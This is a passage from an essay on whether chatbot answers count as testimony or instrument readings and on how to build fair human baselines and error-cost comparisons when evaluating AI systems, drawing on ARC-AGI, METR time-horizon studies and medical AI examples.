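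*Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) contrasts an instrument's reading with a person's answer. When a father called Sam takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer shows 38.2°C, its makers have vouched for the thermometer in general but not for this reading. When Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says yes, she personally vouches for that claim. By this test, a chatbot's answer is like the thermometer's reading, because its developers have never seen the sentence on the user's screen.

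Freiman and Miller reply that people often pass on messages without vouching for them. For example, a constable on patrol wonders how his wife is, and a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour relay his question to her. Her answer, "I'm fine", comes back the same way. The paperboy doesn't know whether she is fine and is responsible only for repeating the message correctly. This makes the difference between people and instruments smaller but doesn't remove it. The constable can still blame the paperboy for garbling the message, whereas nobody is responsible in that way when a chatbot garbles a source in a particular answer.

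Ernest Sosa closes the gap between testimony and instrument readings by treating testimony as a kind of instrument. On his account, we learn from both people and thermometers because what they indicate depends regularly on the facts. Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things and that no instrument is perfect. Even the standard second comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks that tick at slightly different rates. But an imperfect instrument can still give knowledge. As Iizuka points out, someone who reads 1:55:06 on a clock believes only that it is about that time.

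### Quasi-testimony and technology-based belief

Airports use both human staff and computers to announce gate changes. Elizabeth Fricker calls the automated announcements "fake testimony", but she grants that a passenger who finds out that an announcement is automated has no less reason to believe it, because it still passes on something that is known.

Freiman and Miller call such announcements quasi-testimony. A machine's output counts as quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to seem sufficiently like human testimony to the person receiving it, and if it conforms to a standard of accuracy that resembles or derives from the one for human testimony in the same setting. The airport announcement qualifies because passengers expect gate numbers from a computer to be as accurate as those from an employee. The second condition is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which may write a bedtime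 story and a summary of a patient's blood tests within a minute. A user can't tell whether its answer is quasi-testimony until she knows what standard its developers hold it to, and by then she has much of the evidence she would need to judge the answer.

The "quasi" marks several differences from human speech. In 2020 Freiman and Miller wrote that machines' statements are scripted and tied to one context, which is no longer true of chatbots. They also wrote that a small error in a machine's input can cause a large error in its output, and the altered cases in Wu and colleagues' test showed that this can still happen.

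Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes a separate category, technology-based belief, for beliefs people get from a nonhuman source that uses natural language. He argues that theories of instruments explain how people get beliefs from needles and lights, but explain little about how they get them from the content of sentences. Theories of testimony cover sentences, but they assume that the speaker has intentions, is answerable for what she says and can be an object of trust. He also rejects the idea that a chatbot passes on the joint testimony of everyone whose writing went into its training data, because those people never intended to tell its users anything.

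The new category describes chatbots accurately, but Iizuka objects that Freiman doesn't say when a technology-based belief is justified, which is what a user wants to know. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, also doubts that revising our concepts will answer the important questions. He would treat a chatbot as if it were a human witness and see which conclusions about witnesses carry over, much as scientists reason from a model. This works only where a chatbot resembles a witness. For example, we can't apply the rule that a witness who knows the details was probably there, because a chatbot can produce details about anything.

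### The output as testimony proper

Other philosophers see no need for a special category. Christopher Green argues that a belief based on a machine's words and one based on a person's words are both based on testimony if they have the same content and justification, use the same abilities and feel the same to the hearer. According to Freiman and Miller, Billy Wheeler argues that a machine's lack of beliefs doesn't rule out testimony, since Lackey's teacher testifies to a theory she doesn't believe. He also argues that testimony doesn't always require an intention to inform the hearer, since people can learn from a conversation they overhear.

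Wheeler requires that a testifier be capable of deception, and he thinks some robots are. Philip Nickel explains that a machine could be insincere without having a mind if its designers gave it the job of reporting the truth but programmed it to report something else. Freiman and Miller mention an engineer who told them that the recorded message "your call is third in line" may give whatever number the designers think will keep the caller on the line. Car manufacturers also set speedometers to show more than the true speed. But requiring that a testifier be capable of insincerity seems too strict, because an honest gate announcement would then be testimony when an employee makes it but not when a simple computer does.

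Philosophers still disagree about whether machine output counts as testimony. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI systems can give testimony and argues that the label "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the view that chatbots make assertions but find the objections to it weighty. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, plausibly attributes the deadlock to disagreement about what an assertion is, since machine output satisfies some definitions better than others.

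### Neither instrument nor expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning, the training method behind language models and most image-reading programs, fits neither the category of instruments nor that of agents. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on these systems, and asks what justifies that reliance.

Some instruments work by a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the result is a measurable charge. Once scientists know the conditions under which this happens, they can rely on the process without fully explaining it. Astronomers, for example, used telescopes successfully before anyone understood how lenses bend light. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a calculation. Nobody checks every step, but the method rests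 on mathematical principles that people understand. A trained network also carries out a calculation, but nobody can say which principles it follows, or whether it follows any that people could understand.

Trust in experts has a different basis. A physicist can believe a mathematician's theorem without following the proof, because the mathematician has a good reputation and other experts have reviewed the work. Duede thinks this is acceptable only because somebody has examined the proof. Nobody can examine a network's reasons for its output, if it has any, so indirect grounds like the physicist's would not justify believing that output.

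He also denies that a network's test score is enough by itself. Networks with equally good scores can behave very differently in use, and unusual cases may be much more common in the world than in the test.

The argument is strongest for new conditions. Engineers can use physics to predict how a Geiger counter will behave at an untested temperature, but the hospital has no comparable way to predict how its screening program will read the scan of a patient with a metal implant. For the kinds of patient the hospital already treats, its monthly checks are good evidence of how reliable the program is, even if nobody understands how it works. Duede's account of experts also leaves out people like the birdwatcher who can't say how she recognises a flycatcher, but whom others believe because she is usually right.

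Duede wrote about neural networks used in science that output a number or a label. Chatbots can also output arguments, and a mathematician who checks a proof written by a language model has examined the kind of reasons Duede asks for.

### Classifying the belief

Iizuka focuses on how the user treats the machine's output rather than on the machine's nature. A user who takes an answer at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier, while one who uses the answer as evidence for something else regards it as an instrument. People can treat one another in either way. According to a well-known story, the investor Joseph Kennedy sold his shares before the crash of 1929 after a shoeshine boy told him to buy stocks, because he took the boy's enthusiasm as a sign that the boom was nearly over.

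An instrument in this sense has to be stable but, like Bertha before her surgery, it doesn't have to be accurate. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often chose the wrong Japanese word for "reliabilism" but tended to make the same few mistakes, so a philosopher who knew them could correct its translations. A chatbot's quirks are also easier to learn than a person's. Users can repeat a question with small changes, which would be rude with a colleague, and millions can share what they find. However, a new version may have different quirks.

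This proposal explains how two people can use the same answer differently, but Iizuka's division between the two kinds of belief isn't quite right. A nurse who reads 38.2°C on a digital thermometer takes the reading at face value without regarding the thermometer as a testifier.

### Trusting a chatbot as one trusts a person

The parachute argument was about reliance. Pritchard has a separate argument that generative AI can't deserve the kind of trust we place in people. It can be set out as follows:

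1. An informant deserves this kind of trust only if she presents what she believes to be true.
2. A generative model doesn't understand its output, so it neither believes nor disbelieves it.
3. Therefore, a generative model can't deserve this kind of trust.

He supports the first premise with a liar who says something true by mistake. Anyone who trusted the liar would still feel betrayed on finding out. He thinks a pupil of Lackey's teacher who gave up her family's creationism because of the lessons would likewise feel betrayed if she learned that the teacher had never believed them. Pritchard considers this a minimal requirement, since a car salesman can betray a customer's trust without saying anything false, by leaving an obvious misunderstanding uncorrected. For the second premise, he argues that a model only imitates human reasoning, so it is more like a thermometer than a liar. In his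 view, people who trust it as they would a person have fallen for the "ELIZA effect", named after an early chatbot, in which humanlike output leads users to assume humanlike thought.

Some philosophers would reject the second premise. Pritchard acknowledges that some dispute whether models understand anything, and Bell, who assumes that current systems have no mental states, cites philosophers who are more optimistic. Training a model to imitate people doesn't settle what it has learned to do, as suggested by the network that apparently formed a representation of the Othello board. But representing a board is much less than having a belief, so the premise is still neither proven nor refuted.

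The first premise can also be challenged. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) attributes to Simion and Kelp the view that an AI system is trustworthy if it is sufficiently disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. On this view, a diagnostic program could be trustworthy without believing anything. Pritchard could answer that this is just the trust we place in objects.

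A better reply is to accept his conclusion but deny that it gives users a reason to reject the model's answers. He says that the teacher's pupils "can and should rely" on the information she gives them, so a source can fail his test for personal trust and still deserve belief. To show that people shouldn't believe a chatbot, he needs his other argument, that its answers lack modal safety. If the argument about personal trust succeeds, it mainly affects whom users can blame. For example, a lawyer misled by invented cases can feel let down by the chatbot, but only the people who built or advertised it could have betrayed him.

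### What depends on the classification

Responsibility for errors depends partly on whether machine output counts as testimony. We can ask a person who gives false testimony to explain herself, but we can't hold a chatbot to account. Sparrow et al. (2025) conclude in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is a good rule for institutions. If a hospital sends patients a program's results, someone at the hospital should answer for them. But the rule seems too strong as a claim about justified belief. Someone who finds an abandoned thermometer and confirms that it agrees with several good ones can justifiably believe its next reading, even though nobody has accepted responsibility for it.

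Calling the output testimony also makes default belief easier to defend, but only for anti-reductionists, and even they may limit the default to human speakers. Calling it an instrument reading doesn't rule out default belief either, since most of us believe the clock in a stranger's kitchen without any evidence about that clock. According to Freiman and Miller, Goldberg later accepted that the standards instrument makers follow can give users legitimate expectations. That suggests asking whether anything keeps a chatbot's answers to a particular kind of question accurate, rather than whether the chatbot is more like a clock or a witness. A clinic's chatbot may deserve default belief if it only repeats opening hours from a list the staff update every day, but it deserves much less if it starts to recommend doses.

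The classification is most useful as a guide to what evidence to look for. A user needs to know a thermometer's accuracy and the conditions in which it works, and with a witness she also needs to consider whether he has a reason to lie. A chatbot may have no motives, but its designers do, as the message about the telephone queue shows, so users should ask what the company gains from a particular answer. Karnatak and colleagues add that users need help judging individual answers as well as a good overall score. A system should indicate when an answer is uncertain or outside its competence, and should let users inspect and challenge the grounds for it. A list of citations isn't enough unless the user can tell whether each source supports the claim. The system should also not dismiss the knowledge and experience of the people it affects. Karnatak and colleagues treat all these conditions as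 necessary for justified reliance on generative AI in high-stakes work. That may be too demanding for a system with an excellent record on a narrow task, but flagging doubtful answers and letting users inspect and challenge the grounds would help most users decide which answers to check.

Whatever we call the output, the user needs a track record for its source or a substitute for one. A new thermometer has no record of its own, but its manufacturer has tested others of the same design. A jury has no record for a witness it has never met, so the court relies on cross-examination and on whether his story fits the other evidence. If the hospital had its screening program speak each result in a full sentence, the output would come closer to testimony by most of these definitions, but the hospital would still need just as many test cases to know how often the program was right.

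## How to build a fair human baseline

The hospital needs a figure for people before it can say that the program, at 95%, outperforms them. A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on the same task, used for comparison. The hospital's baseline is 90%, but it would have been different if the hospital had tested other doctors, given them more information or chosen other scans, and in some cases it would have been above 95%.

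Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on research about measurement and AI testing to recommend how to design, run and report a human baseline. They turned the recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 baselines from studies of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They conclude that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI dependably, although developers often claim "super-human" results. According to the paper's lay summary, most of the comparisons aren't very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, and others gave people and AI systems effectively different tasks. Readers can't detect either fault from the final percentages, so Wei and colleagues want researchers to report how they made each choice.

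### Which people, and how many

Suppose the hospital's 90% is the average of ten doctors who each read all 1,000 scans, and that their scores were 82, 85, 87, 88, 90, 91, 92, 93, 94 and 98%. The program, at 95%, beats the average and nine of the ten doctors, but not the best one.

The program might not beat a small committee of doctors either. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer will be right in 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of cases. Real doctors would gain less, because some scans mislead nearly everyone. Three readings also cost three times as much as one. But if a hospital already has several doctors read each scan, their joint answer is the fair baseline for the program.

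The same research can also support opposite headlines, depending on which doctors the AI is compared with. A post on the BMJ's website cites a 2025 analysis of 83 studies, in which generative AI was 52.1% accurate at diagnosis. That was about as good as non-expert doctors and significantly worse than experts.

The number of people matters because individuals differ. If only the best three of the ten doctors had volunteered, their average would have been 95%, the same as the program's. The weakest three would have averaged 85%. Showing the three volunteers more scans wouldn't solve this, because it would only measure the same people more precisely. With as much variation as there is among these ten, the 95% confidence interval for doctors in general extends about 12 points either side of the average of three doctors, but only about 3 points either side of the average of ten.

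A standard set by the best person also partly reflects luck. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems with puzzles, gives an example. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games without instructions, and players are scored by comparing the number of actions they take on each level with a human baseline. That baseline was originally the second-best person on each level. But on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make that person's action count impossible to match, however well someone played afterwards. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player. Together with a change to the maximum score per level, this raised scores by only half a percentage point, so the choice of standard sometimes makes little difference.

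### The average person and the panel

The choice of human baseline makes a large difference on ARC-AGI-2. Each task in this test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test, it published two human scores, 60% for the average person and 100% for a "panel" of at least two people. A model that solves 92% of the tasks does far better than the average person but worse than the panel.

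*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about 33 attempts per person. A task could enter the final test sets only if at least two people had solved it. The panel's 100% score therefore results from how ARC Prize selected the tasks and is not the score of any person or team. It shows that ordinary people can solve each task, but not that any one of them could solve all the tasks.

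A panel's score also depends heavily on its size. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of solving a given task, independently of everyone else. If two people try it, the chance that both succeed is 36%. If ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ = 99.8%

More tasks pass with a larger panel, even if its members are no better at puzzles. A task that only one person in five can solve has a 62% chance of passing when ten people try it. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the first version of the test, found that 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried them, and it predicts a higher figure with 1,000 people.

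To compare a model with a panel of ten people, researchers could run it ten times and count the tasks that at least two runs solve. They could also ask the panel to agree on one answer for each task, because a real team facing a new problem has no answer key showing which two members are right.

*ARCANA* (2026) shows how much the selection rule contributes to the human score. It tested people on 200 analogy puzzles and kept all of them, including eight that fewer than two people had solved. The average person scored 69%, while 96% of the puzzles were solved by at least two people. Dropping the other eight, as ARC Prize's rule requires, would have raised the second figure to 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, at least two people beat each game, but in the 25 games for which ARC Prize published full results, players finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

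The human average on ARC-AGI-2 also depends on which tasks are counted and how the results are combined. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of all the grids they attempted, including many that ARC Prize later dropped. For the finished test, the paper gives 66% when all attempts are pooled and 75% when results are aggregated by task. A model that scores 70% is above the human average by the first two figures and below it by the third.

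### Tools, time, training and pay

People's scores also depend on how hard they try. The ARC-AGI-2 volunteers had 90 minutes and received $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for each task they solved. Suppose a volunteer thinks ten minutes' work would give her an 80% chance of solving a hard task, for an expected $4. If she could spend those ten minutes on four easier tasks instead, with a 60% chance of solving each, she would expect to earn $12, so she has a reason to skip the hard one. The volunteers' average score of 60% may therefore understate what people could do if they had a reason to persist.

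Cost can change whether people or an AI system look like the better choice. By the time ARC-AGI-2 came out, OpenAI's early reasoning model o3-preview had scored 75.7% on the first version of the test, compared with 64.2% for the average person. But it cost about $200 a task, while ARC Prize had paid people about $17 a task and thought $2 to $5 was possible. People were the better choice for anyone with $17 to spend on each task. Model prices have fallen steeply since then, so a comparison that includes cost should state its date.

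The hospital's doctors read the test scans without help, but in their ordinary work they also have the patient's notes, earlier scans and colleagues to consult. If they would get 96% right with that help, the program is better than they are at reading an isolated scan but worse at their actual job. The hospital could reasonably test either ability, but only a comparison with the doctors' ordinary work shows what would happen to patients if the program took over. It would be fairer still to give the program the notes too, if it can use them.

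Professionals increasingly use AI, which makes a human baseline harder to define. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do various tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let people use language models on some machine-learning research tasks. This presumably helped them finish sooner, which makes the tasks count as shorter and the models that complete them look less capable. Banning such help would isolate human ability better, but the baseline would be less representative of how people now work.

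People in a human baseline should have the chance to practise on cases outside the test until their scores stop improving. This training is easy to neglect. Machine-learning researchers have long had a similar problem when they compare a new program with a "baseline", which in their field is usually an older method. Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers in *Are We Learning Yet?* and found that researchers often adjust their new method much more carefully than the older one. In research on product recommendation systems, a carefully adjusted older method outperformed all the newer ones. Developers can disadvantage doctors in the same way if they spend months fitting a program to a test and then give the doctors ten minutes to learn unfamiliar viewing software.

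### Which tasks, and how often must the system succeed?

A test can favour people or machines through its choice of tasks. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a low score there doesn't mean a model is worse than people at puzzles in general. METR mostly uses tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically, and these suit current models well.

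Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on each task, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts how often a model succeeds at tasks of a given length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time.

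A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be very far apart. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an estimated 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. The next month, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Even if the correction lowered Claude's 50% horizon by the full 20% and left its 80% horizon unchanged, the 50% horizon would still be about 11 times as long.

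The gap depends on the steepness of the curve, which has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time people need, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. The February figures imply a β of about 0.53. On the same curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take people about nine seconds. That figure is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond what it can support. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an accurate 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort it. But the calculation shows that a 14-hour horizon is weak evidence about work that has to be right nearly every time.

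A model's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can be much higher or lower than 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which of these groups a new task resembles can predict the model's success much more accurately than by assuming a 50% chance.

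People also fail at these tasks, but METR generally measures a task's length by averaging only the times of those who finished it. If ten people try a task and four succeed in about eight hours, it counts as an eight-hour task. A model that succeeds half the time would then be more reliable than the people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with people's own success rate instead of a fixed 50% success rate, and finds that horizons have grown much faster on this measure. This standard is fairer if the people who failed were really trying, but it makes the model look better than it is if they gave up because the pay was poor. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes a different adjustment, treating a task as longer when fewer people could do it.

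For the longest tasks, the human times are mostly estimates. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The previous set had 14 such tasks, six with measured times. A horizon of 14 hours therefore depends largely on experts' guesses about how long people would take. The results are also imprecise for other reasons. The January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Switching to the new task set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed.

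*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, acknowledges in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, again with estimated human times, and some tasks that require judgement. Models designed tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that outperforms most programmers on tasks with a clear right answer may therefore do worse than they do at deciding what is worth doing.

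Results from everyday work vary in the same way. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the company's estimate that its agents finished 46% of these tasks without human intervention. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing software to run finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is informative but imperfect, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve.

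### When experts supply the right answers

Many studies have no later tests like the hospital's to show who was ill. The researchers instead treat one expert's opinion, or the majority view of several, as the truth, which can reverse the result.

Suppose a senior doctor labels the 1,000 scans and gets 100 of them wrong. A second doctor also gets 100 wrong, and because the two trained in the same way, 50 of her mistakes are the same as his. She disagrees with his labels on the 50 scans that only she got wrong and the 50 that only he got wrong, so she scores 900 when his labels are used as the answer key. The program gets only 50 scans wrong, but it shares just five of those mistakes with the senior doctor. It disagrees with him on the 45 scans that only it got wrong and the 95 that only he got wrong, so it scores 860. The program therefore scores 40 points lower than the second doctor, even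 though it labeled 50 more scans correctly.

The distortion can also favor the program. If developers trained a program on the senior doctor's readings and it learned to copy him exactly, it would make all of his mistakes and still score 100%, because the test counts his readings as correct.

When the majority opinion of a group of doctors is used as the correct answer, researchers can compare each doctor with the majority of the other doctors, and the program with the same majorities. This stops doctors from getting credit for agreeing with themselves, but they still get credit for sharing their colleagues' mistakes. Biopsies are a better standard, but doctors seldom order one for a patient who seems well. If the program and the doctors both miss a tumour, there may be no biopsy to reveal it, and both will look more accurate than they are. Following every patient for a year or two would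 reveal many of these missed tumours.

*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* compared commercial software with specialists who read scans of dogs and cats. A commentary on the study objects, among other things, that it had no independent standard of truth, a small sample and inadequate statistics. More than 2,300 clinics were already using the software by March 2024.

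When experts disagree because a case is ambiguous, an answer key with only one answer will mark some sensible readings wrong. ARC Prize gives people and models two guesses at each ARC-AGI-2 task partly for this reason. Strict marking can also change whether a model beats people. On *ARCANA*, the average human score is 69% if answers that differ from the key only by a typing error count as correct, and 58% if they don't. A model that scored 65% and never mistyped would beat the human average only under strict marking.

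### Claims that AI outperforms doctors

Claims that AI outperforms humans are now common in medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of language models outperforming physicians at gathering information, diagnosis, choosing tests and recommending treatment. One example, a system called AMIE, did better than physicians in simulated examinations, but that doesn't yet show how it would perform in a busy clinic.

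*AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* recommends that "outperformance claims should be specific and empirically grounded", and that regulators say what evidence they require. It adds that a system's effectiveness remains uncertain if researchers have tested it only under experimental conditions. For the hospital, a specific claim would be that the program read 950 of 1,000 scans correctly, while ten of the hospital's own doctors, without the patients' notes, averaged 900. This is clumsier than saying that the program outperforms doctors, but a second hospital could use it to judge whether the result is likely to hold there.

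*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Developers should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. If they report something other than the average participant's score, they should justify it, and if they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. The companies gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three reports.

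Academic papers have similar gaps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how researchers reported human judgements of machine-written text in papers from 2023 to 2025. Important details were often missing, even though any information on a point was enough to earn credit. Researchers increasingly use such judgements to check whether language models are good judges of text, so a poorly described group of people can define what counts as a correct judgement.

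In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object to pitting AI against doctors and think the goal should be technology that makes good doctors better. A hospital that shares this goal still needs a baseline, but it should compare doctors who have the AI program with doctors who don't, which requires a clinical trial.

### What would happen without the system

Someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know what would happen otherwise. The generalists in Wu and colleagues' trial are the right baseline for a patient who would never get to see a specialist, but too low a baseline for one who would see a specialist next week. Many people with a worrying symptom would otherwise do nothing, so for them the system should be compared with no care at all.

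Suppose a rural clinic has a general doctor who reads scans correctly 80% of the time. A specialist in the city is right 95% of the time, and a program 88%. A study comparing the program with specialists would correctly report that the program is less accurate. But if none of the clinic's patients can travel to the city, using the program in place of the general doctor gives eight more correct answers for every 100 patients.

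The result changes if some of them would have travelled. When a share s of the patients sees the specialist and the rest see the general doctor, the proportion of correct answers is

0.80(1 − s) + 0.95s = 0.80 + 0.15s

If 10% of patients would have travelled to the specialist in the city, 81.5% of answers would be correct without the program, so the clinic does better with it even if everyone then stays at home. If 60% would have travelled, the baseline is 89%, and answers become slightly worse on average if the program leads all of them to stay at home. The break-even point is about 53% of patients travelling. The clinic can avoid this loss by offering the program only to patients who wouldn't have travelled. In the second case, that would raise the share of correct answers to 92%, even though the program is less accurate than the specialist.

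## Why fewer errors can still be worse

Counting correct answers treats every mistake as equally bad. The rural clinic could raise its share of correct answers and still harm its patients more, if the program's mistakes were much worse than the general doctor's.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the sum, over the kinds of error, of each kind's probability times its cost. Suppose that in every 100 cases people make an average of 9.9 minor errors, which cost 1 unit each, and 0.1 severe errors, which cost 100 units each. A system makes 4.5 minor errors and 0.5 severe ones. The expected losses per 100 cases are

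People: 9.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 19.9

System: 4.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 54.5

The system makes half as many errors but does more than twice as much harm, because it makes five times as many severe ones.

Whether the system is better than people depends on how much worse a severe error is than a minor one. If a severe error is C times as bad, the total harm is 9.9 + 0.1C for people and 4.5 + 0.5C for the system, which are equal when C is 13.5. When C is 10, the system does slightly less harm (9.5 against 10.9), and when C is 1,000, it does far more (504.5 against 109.9). People can make a decision without agreeing on the exact value of C. If a minor error is a needless appointment and a severe one is a missed cancer, almost everyone will think the missed cancer is more than 13.5 times as bad.

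Severe error rates are harder to establish because a track record shows little about rare failures. In a test of 1,000 cases, people would make about one severe error and the system about five, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) calculate in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a hospital needs about 1,000 cases to expect ten instances of a harm that occurs in 1% of cases, so a harm that occurs in 0.1% would require 10,000.

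Even when a test has only two kinds of error, it matters how much harm each kind does. The hospital's program missed 20 ill patients and gave 30 false alarms. Suppose the doctors' 100 errors were 10 missed patients and 90 false alarms. If missing a patient is more than six times as bad as a false alarm, the doctors do less harm.

That may only mean the program needs a different setting. Many such programs calculate a probability q that the patient is ill and answer "disease" when q passes a threshold. If missing an ill patient is m times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is qm for answering "no disease" and 1 − q for answering "disease". The program should answer "disease" whenever q is above 1/(1 + m). If m is 20, the threshold is about 5%, provided the program's probabilities are accurate.

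Language models may already lean toward caution. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared their advice with physicians' on whether patients could manage on their own, needed a visit or needed medical resources. It counted harmful advice separately from needless escalation. Most models escalated needlessly more often than physicians, who made few errors of either kind. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, escalated less than several others but gave substantially more harmful advice on some altered versions of the cases. Wu and colleagues also weighted errors by severity when scoring their models. Most of the severe errors were omissions, which a reader would have missed by checking the advice only for false statements.

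### Errors that come together

Two systems with the same expected loss can have very different losses on a bad day. If an update slightly changes the images from a hospital's scanner, a program that reads them might misread scan after scan until someone notices. These errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together because they share a cause, such as a model, its data or its design.

Suppose a reader makes errors at rate p on N cases, and the correlation between errors on any two cases is r. Each case contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of errors, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of cases contributes a further rp(1 − p). Together these give

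variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

For N = 1,000 and p = 0.05, the average number of errors is 50 whatever r is, but the standard deviation is about 7 when r = 0 and about 69 when r = 0.1. If errors are independent (r = 0), nearly every batch of 1,000 scans contains between 35 and 65 errors. If r = 0.1 and errors follow the beta-binomial, a common statistical model, about half the batches contain 22 errors or fewer, but about one in 20 contains more than 200.

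If each error does the same harm however many others there are, correlation doesn't affect the expected harm. It matters when a large number of errors does disproportionately more harm. Suppose the hospital can promptly recall up to 100 misdiagnosed patients, who each suffer 1 unit of harm, but any others wait months and suffer 5 units each. The expected harm per 1,000 scans is 50 units if errors are independent and, under the same model, about 100 if r = 0.1.

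Correlation also weakens the evidence from a test. With r = 0.1, the hospital learns about as much about the error rate from a batch of 1,000 scans as it would from 1,000/100.9, or roughly ten, independent scans. Confidence intervals that assume independent errors would then be far too narrow. The hospital can reduce this problem by spreading its test over several months and several scanners.

Doctors' errors are correlated too. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, although bacteria cause a large share of them. But a tired doctor's mistakes usually affect only her own patients, while a fault in a widely used program can simultaneously affect every hospital that runs it.

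### Different models, same mistakes

Recent measurements suggest that a hospital trying to avoid this by consulting several models from different companies would gain much less than the number of models implies.

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement: models that answered incorrectly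 chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Random choice is a low standard because some wrong answers would tempt anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using other models' choices to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They had 38 models answer questions from ten tests, five times each, and compared all 703 pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, pairs whose ordinary writing was most alike in structure averaged 0.167, and pairs whose writing was least alike averaged 0.086. Models that write differently seem to fail more independently, but they still share more mistakes than chance would produce.

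The variance formula also implies that a panel of k models whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)r] independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items. Had their errors been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

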